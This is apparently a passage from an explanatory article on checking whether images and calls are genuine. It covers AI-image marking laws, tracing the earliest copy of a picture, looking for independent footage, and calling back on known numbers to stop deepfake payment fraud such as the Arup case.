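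Laws that require marks on AI-generated images should make ordinary synthetic pictures easier to identify, since most people use popular generators and have no reason to remove the mark. These laws will do less to prevent fraud, because someone prepared to impersonate a chief executive will not be deterred by a duty to disclose deepfakes and can use a generator that does not mark its output.

### Checks that do not depend on the picture

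It is often easier to find out whether an event happened than whether a picture is synthetic. One way to start is to look for the earliest copy of the picture, as Snopes did with the one of the Pope, and see who posted it and what they said about it. This search can also expose a real photograph with a false date or caption, which even a perfect detector would pass as genuine. If it turns up an unedited original, comparing the two versions can reveal the kind of small change that nearly all detectors miss.

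This takes time, though. Yu and colleagues point out that people may learn of an edit only days after publication, when a reporter finds the original or the creator explains what they did. A search may also find nothing if the picture is new or somebody has sent it privately.

Another check is to look for independent footage. If a fire had reached the Hollywood sign, many people in Los Angeles would have filmed it from different places. Footage is independent only if it comes from a different camera, so ten accounts sharing the same clip provide no more evidence than one. A lack of other footage is a strong reason to doubt an event that would have had many witnesses, like the arrest of a former president, but a very weak reason to doubt a conversation that somebody claims to have filmed secretly in a bar.

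For payments, a phone call is usually the best check. An employee who receives an unusual request should end the conversation, call the person back on a number from a staff directory or a contract that existed before the request, and ask whether the request is genuine. A number given in the email or during the call may also belong to the fraudster. Because the company already had the number, the employee does not need to judge a face or a voice. At Arup, the video call that reassured the employee was part of the fraud.
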